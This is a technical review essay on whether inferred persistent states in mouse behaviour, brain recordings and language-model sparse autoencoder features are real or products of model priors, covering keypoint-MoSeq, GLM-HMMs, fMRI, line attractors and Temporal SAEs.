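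The new model still has a stickiness parameter, κ, which Weinreb and colleagues adjusted for each dataset until the median syllable lasted 400 milliseconds. The keypoint-MoSeq documentation makes this adjustment part of the normal procedure. *Exporting pose estimates* instructs users to choose κ according to the desired distribution of durations. *Code usage* recommends about 400 milliseconds for rodents and lists reaching the target duration among the checks that a fit has succeeded.

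The researchers therefore set the median of 400 milliseconds themselves, so reporting it as a discovery would be circular. Weinreb and colleagues found that syllables also lasted about 400 milliseconds on average in two datasets from other laboratories. Since they had tuned κ to that target, the agreement isn't evidence that mice in different laboratories share a natural timescale.

Other researchers choose the target in different ways:

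- *Matching the recommended value.* *Social context restructures behavioral syntax in mice* adjusted κ until the median was 10 frames, or roughly 400 milliseconds.
- *Matching another method.* *Machine learning reveals prominent spontaneous behavioral changes and treatment efficacy* used a κ of 10,000 to get syllables about as long as those from a different segmentation program.
- *Matching change points.* *The dynamic state of a prefrontal–hypothalamic–midbrain circuit commands behavioral transitions* used a κ of 5, so that the median syllable matched the spacing of change points in the same recordings.

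Matching change points at least takes the target from the data under study, but the result then depends on the change-point algorithm's settings. *Hyperparameters and model selection*, the guide for state-moseq, a related method for longer states, relies a little more on the data. It recommends trying many values of κ and using the one with the highest log probability, if there is a peak within the target range of durations.

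The values 5 and 10,000 also illustrate how little κ means without the rest of the model. With the other prior weight, α, at 100, as in Weinreb and colleagues' models, a κ of 10,000 gives an expected visit of

$$\frac{\alpha+\kappa}{\alpha}=\frac{10{,}100}{100}=101\text{ frames}$$

before the model sees any data. At 30 frames per second that is 3.4 seconds, far longer than the 400-millisecond target. The evidence in the recordings shortens the visits, by an amount that depends on how many frames and coordinates there are and how well the linear rules fit. Analysts therefore have to find κ by trial and error.

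Differences in duration can still be informative when κ is the same for all animals. If one model fitted to two groups of mice gives longer syllables in the treated group, the target duration can't explain the difference. The analyst would still need to check that the groups' recordings are equally noisy, because jitter can also shorten syllables.

When Weinreb and colleagues fitted their model to walking flies with several values of κ, the segments changed with the timescale. At the shortest timescale, the model divided each stride into six phases. At longer timescales, these merged into two, corresponding to the alternating swings and stances of the legs, and finally into a single segment for walking. All three descriptions follow the fly's movement, but the model doesn't establish that walking has six states. A stride is a continuous cycle, and six segments can cover it just as overlapping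 features covered the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The division between swing and stance has a better physical basis, because a foot either touches the ground or doesn't.

### Checking syllables against other signals

κ affects how many boundaries the model finds, but it doesn't specify where they should go. Weinreb and colleagues therefore checked their positions against a motion sensor on the mouse's head. The head's acceleration and direction changed suddenly at the start of keypoint-MoSeq syllables. They changed much less, or not at all, at boundaries from three other programs.

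This comparison penalizes programs that find too many boundaries. If a mouse changes action 2.5 times per second, a program that reports 15 changes per second will put at least five out of six boundaries where no real change occurs, so the average signal at its boundaries will be weak. The other programs did usually produce very short segments, with medians between 33 and 100 milliseconds. However, their boundaries aligned poorly with changes in the keypoints across a wide range of settings, so one bad choice of parameters doesn't explain the result.

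Brain chemistry is a more independent check on the segmentation than another measurement of movement. Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2023), in *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, measured dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in choosing actions, while 14 mice explored an arena. On average, dopamine dipped around the end of one syllable and peaked during the next. The segmentation used only the video, not the dopamine recordings.

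Weinreb and colleagues found the same pattern with keypoint-MoSeq and added a control. They aligned the dopamine signal to random moments within each syllable instead of to its start. This changed the average signal for keypoint-MoSeq but made little difference for the other programs. The dopamine signal was therefore distinctive at the starts of keypoint-MoSeq syllables, which is good evidence that something really changes there.

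The dopamine recordings by Markowitz and colleagues are not evidence that one state holds between syllable boundaries. When they adjusted for the different lengths of syllables, dopamine peaked near the middle of a syllable and fell towards its end. They also could not identify the current syllable from the size or shape of its dopamine signal.

The researchers also tested whether dopamine affects later behaviour. A computer identified syllables as they happened and activated dopamine-releasing fibres in the striatum whenever the mouse performed a chosen one. Some mice began performing that syllable more often, and the increase lasted into later sessions without stimulation. Other syllables didn't become more common. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (2025) interprets this as support for dopamine's role as a teaching signal, even without an obvious reward.

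Markowitz and colleagues suggest that syllables may be natural units for the brain, partly because stimulation covered only a fraction of each syllable but strengthened all of it. Another of their experiments weakens that inference. When they stimulated only during the fastest quarter of a syllable's performances, the mice later performed it faster, and stimulating only during the slowest quarter made it slower. Speed is continuous, and the researchers chose the cutoffs. If dopamine can reinforce "faster than this cutoff", then reinforcing a syllable shows that the mouse's brain can distinguish the target movement from others, but not that the syllable has natural edges.

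### One action at several speeds

Speed also causes a problem inside the model, because each autoregressive state has only one linear rule. The same dart can be fast or slow, and the model fits both versions most easily with two states.

Costacurta, Duncker and colleagues, in *Distinguishing discrete and continuous behavioral variability using warped autoregressive HMMs*, added a continuous variable for speed, $\tau_t$, which lies between −1 and 1:

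$$x_{t+1}=x_t+2^{\tau_t}\big(A_kx_t+b_k\big)+\text{noise}$$

The movement is twice as fast at $\tau_t=1$ as at $\tau_t=0$, and half as fast at $\tau_t=-1$, so a fast dart and a slow dart can now share one state.

They first tried this on simulated data with two states, clockwise and anticlockwise rotation, at five speeds. The table gives the average log likelihood on new data, where higher is better.

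| Model | Score on new data |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2 states | −0.155 |
| Ordinary, 4 states | −0.030 |
| Ordinary, 10 states | 0.037 |
| Adjustable speed, 2 states | 0.066 |
| True model | 0.077 |

The ordinary model kept predicting better as it gained states, up to ten, which is enough for one state per combination of direction and speed. An analyst choosing the number of states by predictive score would conclude that the system had ten states when it had two.

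The same appears to happen with real mice. Costacurta and colleagues reanalysed the original MoSeq recordings and found that an ordinary model needed 40 syllables to predict new data about as well as a 25-syllable model with adjustable speed. A more flexible version, in which the continuous variable could change more than the speed of the movement, needed only 10. So the number of syllables depends heavily on how much continuous variation the model allows.

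Not all of the extra states came from differences in speed. When experts labelled the syllables, the adjustable-speed model had half as many kinds of rear as the ordinary model but a similar number of kinds of dart, perhaps because darts also differ in direction or posture. All of these models assume that discrete syllables exist, so the comparison can't show how well a fully continuous description would do.

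Extra states can also add boundaries. If a mouse speeds up in the middle of a dart, the ordinary model may switch from a slow-dart state to a fast-dart state.

*The Recurrent Sticky Hierarchical Dirichlet Process Hidden Markov Model* (2024) mentions the same speed problem and reports smoother segments in video of a mouse with its head held still. The model used nearly as many states as Zhou and colleagues' version of the sticky model. A stronger persistence prior would also give smoother segments, so the smoothness isn't evidence that the new boundaries are more accurate.

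Ignoring continuous variation is sometimes a reasonable simplification. *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* (2026) acknowledges that behaviour has many continuous dimensions but ignores them to study sequences of discrete actions. Its conclusions depend on that simplification, so they can't be used to justify it.

### Switching and drifting strategies

Hidden Markov models can also describe how an animal makes decisions. In a typical experiment, a mouse sees a faint pattern on the left or right and reports the side. It usually answers well, but sometimes it seems to ignore the pattern or favour one side. Researchers describe its strategy on trial $t$ by a list of weights $w_t$ on the inputs $x_t$:

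$$P(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w_t\cdot x_t}}$$

The inputs include the stimulus and often the recent history. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making*, for example, uses the current stimulus, the side of the previous choice and the side that was correct on the previous trial.

There are two popular ways to let the weights change. In a *GLM-HMM*, a hidden Markov model switches among a few fixed sets of weights, so a strategy lasts for many trials and then changes at once. PsyTrack, which Nicholas Roy and colleagues described in 2021 in *Extracting the dynamics of behavior in sensory decision-making experiments*, lets each weight take a small random step after every trial:

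$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\eta_t$$

Both models have a persistence prior. The GLM-HMM has a high self-transition probability, and PsyTrack has a small variance for the steps $\eta_t$. The data determine the strength of each prior, but the choice of model determines whether the strategy appears to jump or drift.

Zoe Ashwood and colleagues argued for jumps between strategies in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making* (2022). They found an "engaged" state, in which mice relied heavily on the stimulus, and biased states, in which mice made more errors. The states usually lasted for tens to hundreds of trials. A three-state GLM-HMM predicted held-out choices better than either PsyTrack or a model with one strategy and random lapses.

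To see how well such scores separate models, suppose a mouse alternates every 100 trials between a state where it is right 90% of the time and one where it is right 60% of the time. A model that always predicts 75% loses about 0.09 bits per trial compared with one that is given the current state. A drifting model that takes 20 trials to adjust after each switch loses about 0.03 bits per trial. Most of the possible improvement therefore comes from following the changes at all, and the rest comes from representing them as jumps. Over thousands of trials, even 0.03 bits per trial adds up to a large difference, but small errors elsewhere in the models could matter just as much.

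Besides jumping rather than drifting, a GLM-HMM can return to a strategy it has used before, while PsyTrack's random walk has no tendency to return to earlier weights. If a mouse drifted smoothly in and out of engagement, the GLM-HMM might still outperform PsyTrack because it has learned the weights typical of engagement. A fairer continuous model would let the weights drift but pull them back towards typical values. Ashwood and colleagues' result is good evidence that trained mice return to similar strategies, and moderate evidence that they switch between them abruptly.

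Whether behaviour switches between distinct states may depend on whether the animal is already trained. A trained mouse may have a few established habits to switch between, which a mouse that is still learning may lack. Roy and colleagues designed PsyTrack partly to follow learning, during which an animal's reliance on the stimulus can grow over days.

Later studies have connected the states with other measurements. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* (2024) trained mice on a running wheel to classify sounds or moving patterns, with long gaps between trials to encourage a wide range of arousal. The mice switched between several performance states, which were related to arousal and to movements that weren't part of the task, so the states are unlikely to be only an effect of the model. But arousal varies continuously, so a smoothly changing strategy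 could be related to it too.

*Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* (2025) reviews work in which mice relied on different neural circuits in different GLM-HMM states. This is stronger evidence that the states correspond to real differences in the brain. It would support abrupt switching only if the circuits changed over at the state boundary rather than gradually around it.

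### Brain states at rest

Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. While people rest in the scanner, the signals from different brain regions rise and fall together, and the pattern of correlations seems to change over time. Many researchers have interpreted these changes as the brain moving between discrete states.

In *Brain network dynamics are hierarchically organized in time* (2017), Diego Vidaurre, Stephen Smith and Mark Woolrich fitted a hidden Markov model with 12 states to resting scans from 820 people. They reported that the states formed two groups, one involving sensory and motor regions and the other involving regions for higher cognition. The brain tended to move between states in the same group. The share of time people spent in each group was partly heritable and related to their cognitive abilities.

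Measuring brain activity through blood flow makes states look persistent. Blood flow responds to neural activity over several seconds, so even a very brief event produces a slow rise and fall. Like a moving average, this adds correlation between neighbouring measurements before any model is fitted.

Estimated correlations also fluctuate by chance in short stretches of data. Suppose two regions have a constant correlation of 0.5, and a one-minute window contains the equivalent of 20 independent measurements. After Fisher's transformation, the estimate has a standard error of approximately $1/\sqrt{17}=0.24$, so in 95% of windows the estimated correlation would fall between about 0.07 and 0.77. A plot of these estimates over time would seem to show the connection strengthening and weakening, even though the true correlation stayed constant.

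In *On the Stability of BOLD fMRI Correlations*, also from 2017, Timothy Laumann and colleagues compared real scans with simulated data that had an unchanging correlation structure. Chance fluctuations explained most of the apparent changes during rest. Head movement explained the largest part of the remainder, and drowsiness some more. Laumann and colleagues concluded that a single correlation structure may adequately describe the resting brain in these scans.

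Raphaël Liégeois and colleagues reached a more qualified conclusion in *Interpreting temporal fluctuations in resting-state functional connectivity MRI*, published the same year. They compared real scans with phase-randomised and autoregressive surrogates, which are stationary, linear and Gaussian. For most participants, the scans didn't differ significantly from the surrogates.

A stationary process can have discrete states. "Stationary" means that the statistical rules don't change over time, and a hidden Markov model with a fixed transition matrix satisfies that definition even though it keeps switching between states. Failing to reject stationarity therefore doesn't rule out discrete brain states.

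Liégeois and colleagues also found that a first-order autoregressive model explained the changing correlations better than a model in which successive moments are unrelated. So the order of the measurements contains information about brain activity. This supports persistence but not discrete states, since the autoregressive model has none.

The relationship between brain states and behaviour, which defenders of the states often cite, could arise even if each person's correlations never changed. People differ in their average correlations, and the model will assign more of someone's recording to state A if their average resembles that state. The time assigned to each state would then be heritable and related to cognition simply because the average is.

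In *Behavioural relevance of spontaneous, transient brain network interactions in fMRI* (2021), Vidaurre and colleagues addressed the objection that the changes in correlation are all noise. They compared predictions based on changing correlations with predictions based on average correlations and on brain anatomy. Some aspects of intelligence were related only to the changing correlations. This answers the objection well, but it doesn't settle whether the brain switches between discrete states, because a continuous process could carry the same information. The slow changes that Matsui and colleagues found in the statistics of their scans are another reason for caution about discrete states.

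### Inhibiting taste cortex before and after a transition

Experiments that change neural activity can test whether an inferred transition matters. Narendra Mukherjee and colleagues ran such a test in rats in *Impact of precisely-timed inhibition of gustatory cortex on taste behavior depends on single-trial ensemble dynamics* (2019). When a rat tastes something bitter, it eventually gapes, opening its mouth wide to expel the substance. Before it gapes, neurons in its taste cortex go through several firing patterns. The last change, to a pattern related to the coming action, is sudden across the population and happens at different times on different trials. Gaping usually follows 0.2 to 0.3 seconds later.

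Mukherjee and colleagues used light to inhibit the taste cortex for half a second. Inhibition before the transition delayed gaping, but inhibition after it had no significant effect on when gaping began. Because the transition time varied between trials, inhibition at the same moment after tasting could come before the transition in some trials and after it in others. The time since tasting therefore can't explain the difference.

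This is strong evidence that the transition marks a real change in the cortex's influence on behaviour, and a persistence prior could not have produced this result. The evidence that the change is discrete is weaker. The cortex could build up a signal gradually, with other brain areas taking over the movement once the signal reaches a threshold. Inhibition would then delay gaping before the threshold and have no effect after it. Comparing the delays at several times close to the transition, as suggested earlier for language models, could help distinguish a jump from a fast ramp.

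### Pushing activity along a line in the hypothalamus

In the hypothalamus, a model with discrete switches led researchers to a continuous variable. Aditya Nair and colleagues recorded neurons in a region that controls aggression while male mice encountered other mice. They fitted a recurrent switching linear dynamical system and reported the result in 2023 in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*. One dimension of the activity decayed very slowly, with a time constant of more than 50 seconds. If nothing else affects such a dimension, its level after $t$ seconds is

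$$x(t)=x(0)\,e^{-t/50}$$

About 82% of the original level remains after 10 seconds and 37% after 50. Activity in the other dimensions fades much faster, so the population settles towards a line and then moves slowly along it, an arrangement called a *line attractor*. Higher positions on the line corresponded to more intense aggression, and mice with longer time constants were more aggressive.

A slow dimension in a fitted model could result from slow changes in what the mouse was doing or seeing. Amit Vinograd and colleagues therefore tested the dimension directly in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (2024). They found similar activity in mice whose heads were held still while they watched a fight, so they could stimulate chosen neurons with a laser while recording the others.

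Stimulating neurons that contributed to the line raised activity, which stayed raised after the pulse ended, and further pulses added to it. When stimulation of other neurons moved the activity off the line, the activity quickly returned to it. The second result is an important control because fluorescent calcium sensors respond slowly and can make brief activity look persistent. A slow sensor would have affected both groups of neurons, but only the first group showed lasting activity.

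The response to successive pulses also distinguishes the line from a simple on/off state. An on/off state would jump once a pulse was strong enough, and later pulses would not change it. Here, each pulse could move the activity to a new level, which then lasted. The experiment is strong evidence of persistence and evidence against a single discrete switch, even though it was based on a model built to find switches.

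The animals in that experiment could only watch, so it doesn't show whether this lasting activity makes a mouse attack. George Mountoufaris and colleagues came closer to testing that in 2024, in *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling*. They disrupted the receptors for two signalling molecules, oxytocin and vasopressin, in the same type of neuron. The line attractor disappeared and the mice attacked less, while overall neural activity fell only slightly. Losing the receptors could have reduced aggression in some other way, but the result fits the idea that the persistent activity helps sustain aggression.

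## Language-model features trained to stay active

Researchers can train language-model features to persist across tokens before any segmentation begins. They do this because ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are based on the opposite assumption, that the features at one token are unrelated to those at the next. That assumption can also distort the output by making a steady property seem to flicker.

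### The independence assumption in ordinary SAEs

An SAE approximates the activation $x_t$ at token $t$ by $Dz_t$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and $z_t$ lists how active each feature is. Training minimises

$$\sum_t\Big(\|x_t-Dz_t\|^2+\lambda R(z_t)\Big)$$

The penalty $R$ grows with the amount of feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. If the penalty is a negative log prior, the sum over tokens becomes a product of probabilities:

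$$P(z_1,\dots,z_n)\propto\prod_t e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$$

The prior has an identical, separate factor for each token, so it treats the features at different tokens as independent draws from one distribution. Lubana and colleagues derive this for four common kinds of SAE, including two that replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. Shuffling the tokens' activations would not change the training loss.

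Features can persist under an independence prior because similar activations still produce similar features. The prior itself does not favor staying in a state over switching, like a two-state hidden Markov model with a self-transition probability of 0.5.

Lubana and colleagues argue that the prior is nevertheless a poor match for language models, partly because the preceding 500 tokens account for up to 80% of an activation's variance. They calculated that figure by fitting a weighted combination of the preceding activations to each activation.

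The 80% figure overstates how predictable an activation is, because the method fits a separate set of weights to each activation, using the activation itself. Some of the match also comes from geometry. Activations in Gemma 2 2B, one of the models in the study, have 2,304 dimensions, so 500 arbitrary directions would capture 22% of the variance if it were spread evenly, and more if it were concentrated in a few common directions. When Lubana and colleagues trained a model to approximate each activation from a learned average of earlier tokens, the approximation explained only 29% to 40% of the variance. The 80% figure also doesn't depend on the order of the 500 tokens, so it can't measure how long anything lasts.

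Their other evidence concerns the number of features an activation needs. They compared activations at the same position in many texts and estimated how many directions the activations varied in. The number of directions grew steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the tokens within each text. An SAE that expects the same number of active features at every position may therefore use too few features later in a text.

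### How a sparsity budget makes features flicker

An SAE that may use only $K$ features at a token can reproduce variation in at most $K$ directions with any fixed set of features. If the activations near some point vary in more than $K$ directions, the SAE must use different sets for activations that are very close together to keep the error low. Lubana and colleagues prove this and call it *support switching*.

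In a small example, activations are vectors of length one in a plane, and an SAE has two features, at 0° and 40°, but can use only one per token. It uses whichever is closer to the activation, so it switches at 20°. If the activation's angle alternates between 19° and 21°, the active feature changes at every token, although the activation moves by only 2°.

The same budget can also create clean segments. If the angle rises steadily from 0° to 40° over 400 tokens, the first feature is active for 200 tokens and the second for the next 200. The first feature's value falls only from 1 to 0.94 before it drops to zero. A plot would show two plateaus with a sharp boundary, even without a persistence prior.

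The proof shows that switches exist between some nearby activations, but not that neighbouring tokens often fall on opposite sides of one. Luo and colleagues, who developed Persistent SAEs, provide better evidence that this matters in practice. They took an ordinary SAE's reconstruction of a token and added a weighted contribution from the features active a few tokens earlier. This recovered part of the error on held-out documents. The benefit shrank as the gap between the tokens grew, and disappeared when the earlier features came from unrelated text. When the features came from the immediately preceding token, most of the fitted weights were positive, so the activation usually still contained more of a recently active feature's direction than the SAE's reconstruction did.

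Some flicker is therefore an artefact of the SAE. The experiment doesn't show how much, and other features may really respond to single words.

### Temporal SAEs

The Temporal SAEs of Bhalla and colleagues divide the dictionary into *high-level* features (the designated fifth mentioned earlier) and *low-level* features. The high-level features must reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, and the low-level features help reconstruct the rest. This nested design comes from the Matryoshka SAE.

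The new part is a *contrastive loss*, which applies only to the high-level features. Let $h_t^{(i)}$ be their values at token $t$ of text $i$, and let $s$ be the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of values are proportional and 0 when they have no active features in common. For a batch of $N$ pairs of neighbouring tokens, half of the loss is

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\big(h_t^{(i)},h_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\big(h_t^{(i)},h_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

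The other half swaps the roles of the two tokens. The numerator rewards similarity to the token's own neighbour, and the denominator penalises similarity to tokens from other texts. Without the denominator, high-level features that never changed could minimise the loss. Cosine similarity ignores size, so doubling or halving all the features together doesn't affect the loss.

Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. To see what the features represented, they trained probes on the features from the last 20 tokens of each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The probes were trained to predict the question's subject, which question the token came from, and the token's part of speech.

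| Measure | Temporal SAE compared with ordinary SAEs | Relation to the contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness of high-level features | Smoother | Nearly repeats it |
| Which question a token came from | More accurate | Close to it, because training rewards distinguishing texts |
| Subject of the question | More accurate | More distant, because training used no subject labels |
| Part of speech | About as accurate | Separate |
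| Reconstruction of activations | About as accurate | Separate |

The subject result is the best evidence that the training found something useful. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival method, reproduced part of this benefit on a different model. It trained a Temporal SAE on Qwen3.5-9B and used its features to match passages from the same document that had few words in common. The correct passage was among the top five candidates 64.1% of the time, the best result for any SAE the paper trained on single tokens. Matching passages from one document is close to what the contrastive loss rewards, but having so few shared words makes the test harder.

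Smoothness is much weaker evidence, because the training mostly sorted smooth and jumpy features into separate groups. The main measure is each active feature's largest change between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation, so lower scores are smoother. On Gemma, the high-level features scored 0.10, compared with 0.15 for the corresponding group in a Matryoshka SAE. But the low-level features scored 0.15 against 0.12, and the scores for all features together were nearly the same, at 0.13 and 0.14.

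This measure is also a poor indicator of plateaus. It counts only the largest jump, so a feature that stays on for 100 tokens and then switches off once can score as badly as one that switches at every token, while a slow ramp gets the best score.

The Temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance in Gemma's activations, compared with 75% and 76% for the two ordinary SAEs. Because its steadier features fit the activations about as well as the ordinary ones, the extra steadiness comes from the prior.

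### What the ablations changed

Bhalla and colleagues trained variants of the Temporal SAE on Pythia and measured the accuracy of probes that used five features. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the standard Temporal SAE.

| Change to the training | Subject | Question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random earlier token, up to about 25 back | −2 | +11 | −10 |
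| Make half of the features high-level | +2 | +9 | −8 |
| Make a tenth of the features high-level | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Reward similarity without comparing texts | −7 | −10 | +1 |

The first two rows show that the analyst's choices directly affect what the features represent. Comparing tokens that are further apart produces features that are better at identifying the text but worse at identifying its grammar. A researcher who found many features describing the whole conversation would need to report the distance used, because a different one could have produced fewer.

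The last row shows results with the contrastive loss replaced by a penalty on the squared difference between neighbouring tokens' features. This penalty is a more direct persistence prior, yet the probes for subject and question got worse. The contrastive loss may therefore help largely by teaching the SAE what distinguishes one text from another, with persistence as a by-product. However, the high-level features also became less smooth, so the penalty may just have been too weak, or the SAE may have reduced it by shrinking the features' values.

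The division into high-level and low-level features was also incomplete. Researchers could identify parts of speech from the low-level features alone, but the high-level features contained about as much of that information. "High-level" therefore describes how researchers trained a feature, and they still have to check what it represents.

Steering shows that the Temporal SAE's high-level features can influence what Gemma writes. Bhalla and colleagues increased the activity of 30 features, one at a time, while the model generated text. The Temporal SAE's high-level features gave a better balance between introducing the intended concept and keeping the text coherent. Under strong steering, a medical feature still produced a plausible case report, while the corresponding Matryoshka feature produced a string of repeated digits. But steering keeps a feature's activity raised at every token, so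 the experiment can't show that the model normally keeps the feature active for that long.

### Joined passages

The most striking plots come from texts that Bhalla and colleagues joined together, such as a passage from Newton's *Principia* followed by a genetics question and then the Bhagavad Gita. The Temporal SAE's strongest features change clearly at each join and stay fairly steady in between, while those of the Matryoshka SAE fluctuate throughout and don't separate the passages.

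However, the boundaries are already in the text. Subject, vocabulary and style all change at the same token, so counting physics, biology and religious words in a sliding window could find the same boundaries. The plots are a useful check that the persistence prior isn't strong enough to blur a large, sudden change, but they don't show that the model enters a lasting state or that the features would segment an ordinary answer correctly.

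A sequence that moved gradually from one subject to another would be a harder test. Each feature should then rise and fall gradually. If the SAE still produced abrupt changes, its sparsity budget could be creating them, as in the example with two angles.

These plots also show that, in a sequence of four passages, some features continued to fire after the subject had changed. A Temporal SAE computes each token's features from that token's activation alone, so this delay can't come from smoothing across tokens at run time, as it would with a moving average of probe scores. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the activation still contained information about the earlier passage. The features might instead be broad enough to fit both passages. Running the later passage on its own would help distinguish these explanations, because only features that depend on the earlier text should disappear.

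Some researchers already use Temporal SAEs as measuring tools. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, tracks how often reasoning features fire as a model learns from problems with checkable answers. It applies the same SAE at every stage of training, so the persistence prior stays fixed. Changes between stages can therefore be meaningful, but how long a feature stays active at any one stage is harder to interpret.

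### Separating the predictable from the new

Lubana and colleagues' alternative, *Temporal Feature Analysis*, divides each activation into two parts:

$$x_t\approx D\,z_{p,t}+D\,z_{n,t}$$

The *predictable* part, $z_{p,t}$, is a weighted average of the features of earlier tokens. An attention layer computes the weights by comparing the current activation with the earlier ones. The *novel* part, $z_{n,t}$, is an ordinary sparse code for the remainder. Only the novel part has to satisfy the independence assumption, and Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be wrong even there.

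Averaging over earlier tokens can make the predictable part smooth regardless of what the model is doing. If the layer gave equal weight to the latest 100 tokens, neighbouring averages would have a correlation of 0.99 even if the tokens' inputs were unrelated. The learned weights can concentrate on far fewer tokens, so the amount of smoothing varies with the text.

The full method reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs. On ordinary web text, the predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction's size but explained only 17% of the variance by itself, compared with 66% for the novel part. So most of the variation between activations was new at each token. The predictable part accounts for a large component that activations share, which may include a nearly constant average.

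To test whether the predictable part follows events, Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 short stories with sudden changes of event and label each event's start and end. They subtracted the average features and compared pairs of tokens. In the predictable part, tokens from the same event were much more similar than tokens from different events. In the novel part and in the ordinary SAEs, similarity between tokens was generally low.

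Distance alone could produce some of this result. In a 120-token story with four equal events, two tokens from the same event are 10.3 tokens apart on average, while two from different events are 50 apart. Any smooth signal would make same-event pairs more similar, even if it were unrelated to the events. A fairer comparison would use pairs the same distance apart, some within an event and some across a boundary. Shifting the event labels along the story would also give a baseline.

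The plots of individual stories are more persuasive because they show blocks of similar tokens that roughly match the events, and smoothing alone wouldn't produce that match. But as with the joined passages, the changes are in the text itself. Blocks also appeared in a version trained only to predict, although they were less sharp and the reconstruction error was more than twice as high.

Lubana and colleagues split the activations' fluctuations into slow and fast halves and compared each half's pattern of similarities with that of the features, on a scale where 1 means the patterns are the same. The predictable part of their method's features, a weighted average of past tokens, scored 0.75 with the slow half, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37. Such an average should match slow fluctuations, so its higher score mainly confirms that the method works as designed. The ordinary SAEs' scores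 do show that they capture some slow structure without a persistence prior.

An experiment with word grids provides more independent evidence. Lubana and colleagues placed nine words on a three-by-three grid and gave a language model a 500-token random walk among neighbouring words. The predictable features recovered the layout of the grid, which the model could have learned only from that text. The researchers then replaced the final token's representation with one for a different word. For four of the nine words, the model's next-word predictions changed as the grid implied. The grid stays the same for the whole text, even though the current word changes at every step.

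### Features for a whole turn

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* gives each turn of a conversation a single set of features, so features cannot flicker within a turn. These features reconstruct only the turn's mean activation. The researchers trained this SAE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 128 active features per turn. The table gives the reconstruction error as a share of the activations' squared size, so an SAE that always output zero would score 1.

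| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on turn averages | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Trained on single tokens | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Trained on both, with nested groups | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The turn-averaged SAE reconstructs single-token activations less accurately than outputting zero would. Its features describe averages over a turn, which look quite unlike the activation at any one token. Running this SAE token by token to find where a feature begins would therefore be unreliable.

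The mean also can't show how long a direction stayed active. A direction that contributes 0.1 at each of 200 tokens has the same average as one that contributes 2 at ten scattered tokens and nothing at the rest. Rearranging the activations within the turn wouldn't change any of the features.

The turn averages work well for describing a turn. When a language model judged which list of features described a turn more completely, the turn-averaged list won 87.9% of its comparisons. This result depends on how the judge is run. In a check of four ways of running it, the turn-averaged list won between 62.7% and 83.1% of comparisons in three, but only 49.1% in the fourth. A text-similarity measure, which needs no judge, also slightly favoured the turn averages. Lists from the single-token SAE were better for picking out the exact turn from ten candidates, with 95.0% accuracy against 73.9%, because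 they contained more distinctive details.

The study starts from the scattered firing of conceptual features in ordinary SAEs, which bears more directly on persistence. The researchers don't report how common this scattering is, and it could have two causes. The model may store information at particular tokens. The study cites earlier findings that a full stop can contain a summary of its sentence, and that the last token of a name holds much of the model's information about the person or thing. Alternatively, the information may be present throughout while the sparsity budget keeps switching the feature off. Measuring how strongly each activation points in the feature's direction, without any cutoff, would help separate these explanations. In Luo and colleagues' documents, this signal outlasted the feature's firing by much more for some features than for others. Each explanation is probably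 right for some features.

Wang and colleagues averaged over shorter chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. In a random sample of features from an SAE trained on these chunks, 34.8% were judged in a blinded test to represent a concept rather than a word or format, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary SAE. The chunk features also detected 66% of passages in which a model switched from one line of reasoning to another, even after the researchers removed cue words such as "wait". The ordinary SAE and the Temporal SAE each detected under 5%. Training features to activate similarly on neighbouring tokens evidently doesn't capture every meaning that takes several tokens to express.

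Another of their SAEs learns to predict the average activation of a neighbouring chunk. Its features were the most likely to fire in both of two adjacent chunks, after subtracting the rate for chunks from different documents. The baseline is good, but the training rewards this persistence. The model also processed each chunk without access to the other, so a feature that fired in both must have been responding to similar content in the two texts. This result therefore can't be evidence that the model carried anything forward.

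### Learning how long each feature lasts

Temporal SAEs require the researcher to decide in advance how many features should persist. Luo and colleagues' Persistent SAEs instead learn a separate coefficient $\lambda_j$ for each feature $j$:

$$m_{j,t}=\lambda_j\,m_{j,t-1}+(1-\lambda_j)\,a_{j,t}$$

Here $a_{j,t}$ is the feature's response to the current token. The SAE reconstructs the activation from the running values $m_{j,t}$, which are exponential averages with a separate rate for each feature. With $\lambda_j=0.99$, half of the value remains after 69 tokens, and with $\lambda_j=0$ the feature has no memory.

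Most features learned short timescales, and a small group learned long ones. The pattern was similar across starting points, training lengths and model sizes. This is decent evidence against assuming that a fixed fifth of the features should be slow. The learned rates also agreed with the activations, since directions with a higher $\lambda_j$ stayed raised for longer after their feature fired. That measurement doesn't use the running average.

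The running values still can't show exactly when a state ends. If a property lasts for 100 tokens and stops abruptly, a feature with $\lambda_j=0.99$ will fade over the next hundred tokens or more. Its duration on a plot therefore depends on both how long the property lasted and how slowly the feature decays.

### Using these features to measure duration

| Method | Evidence it can give | What it leaves open |
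|---|---|---|
| Temporal SAE | When a feature fires, token by token | Whether it would last as long without the contrastive loss |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | How closely an activation resembles its past, and where that changes | Whether a block is a real plateau or an average of changing values |
| Turn-averaged SAE | Which properties differ between turns | When a property starts or stops within a turn |

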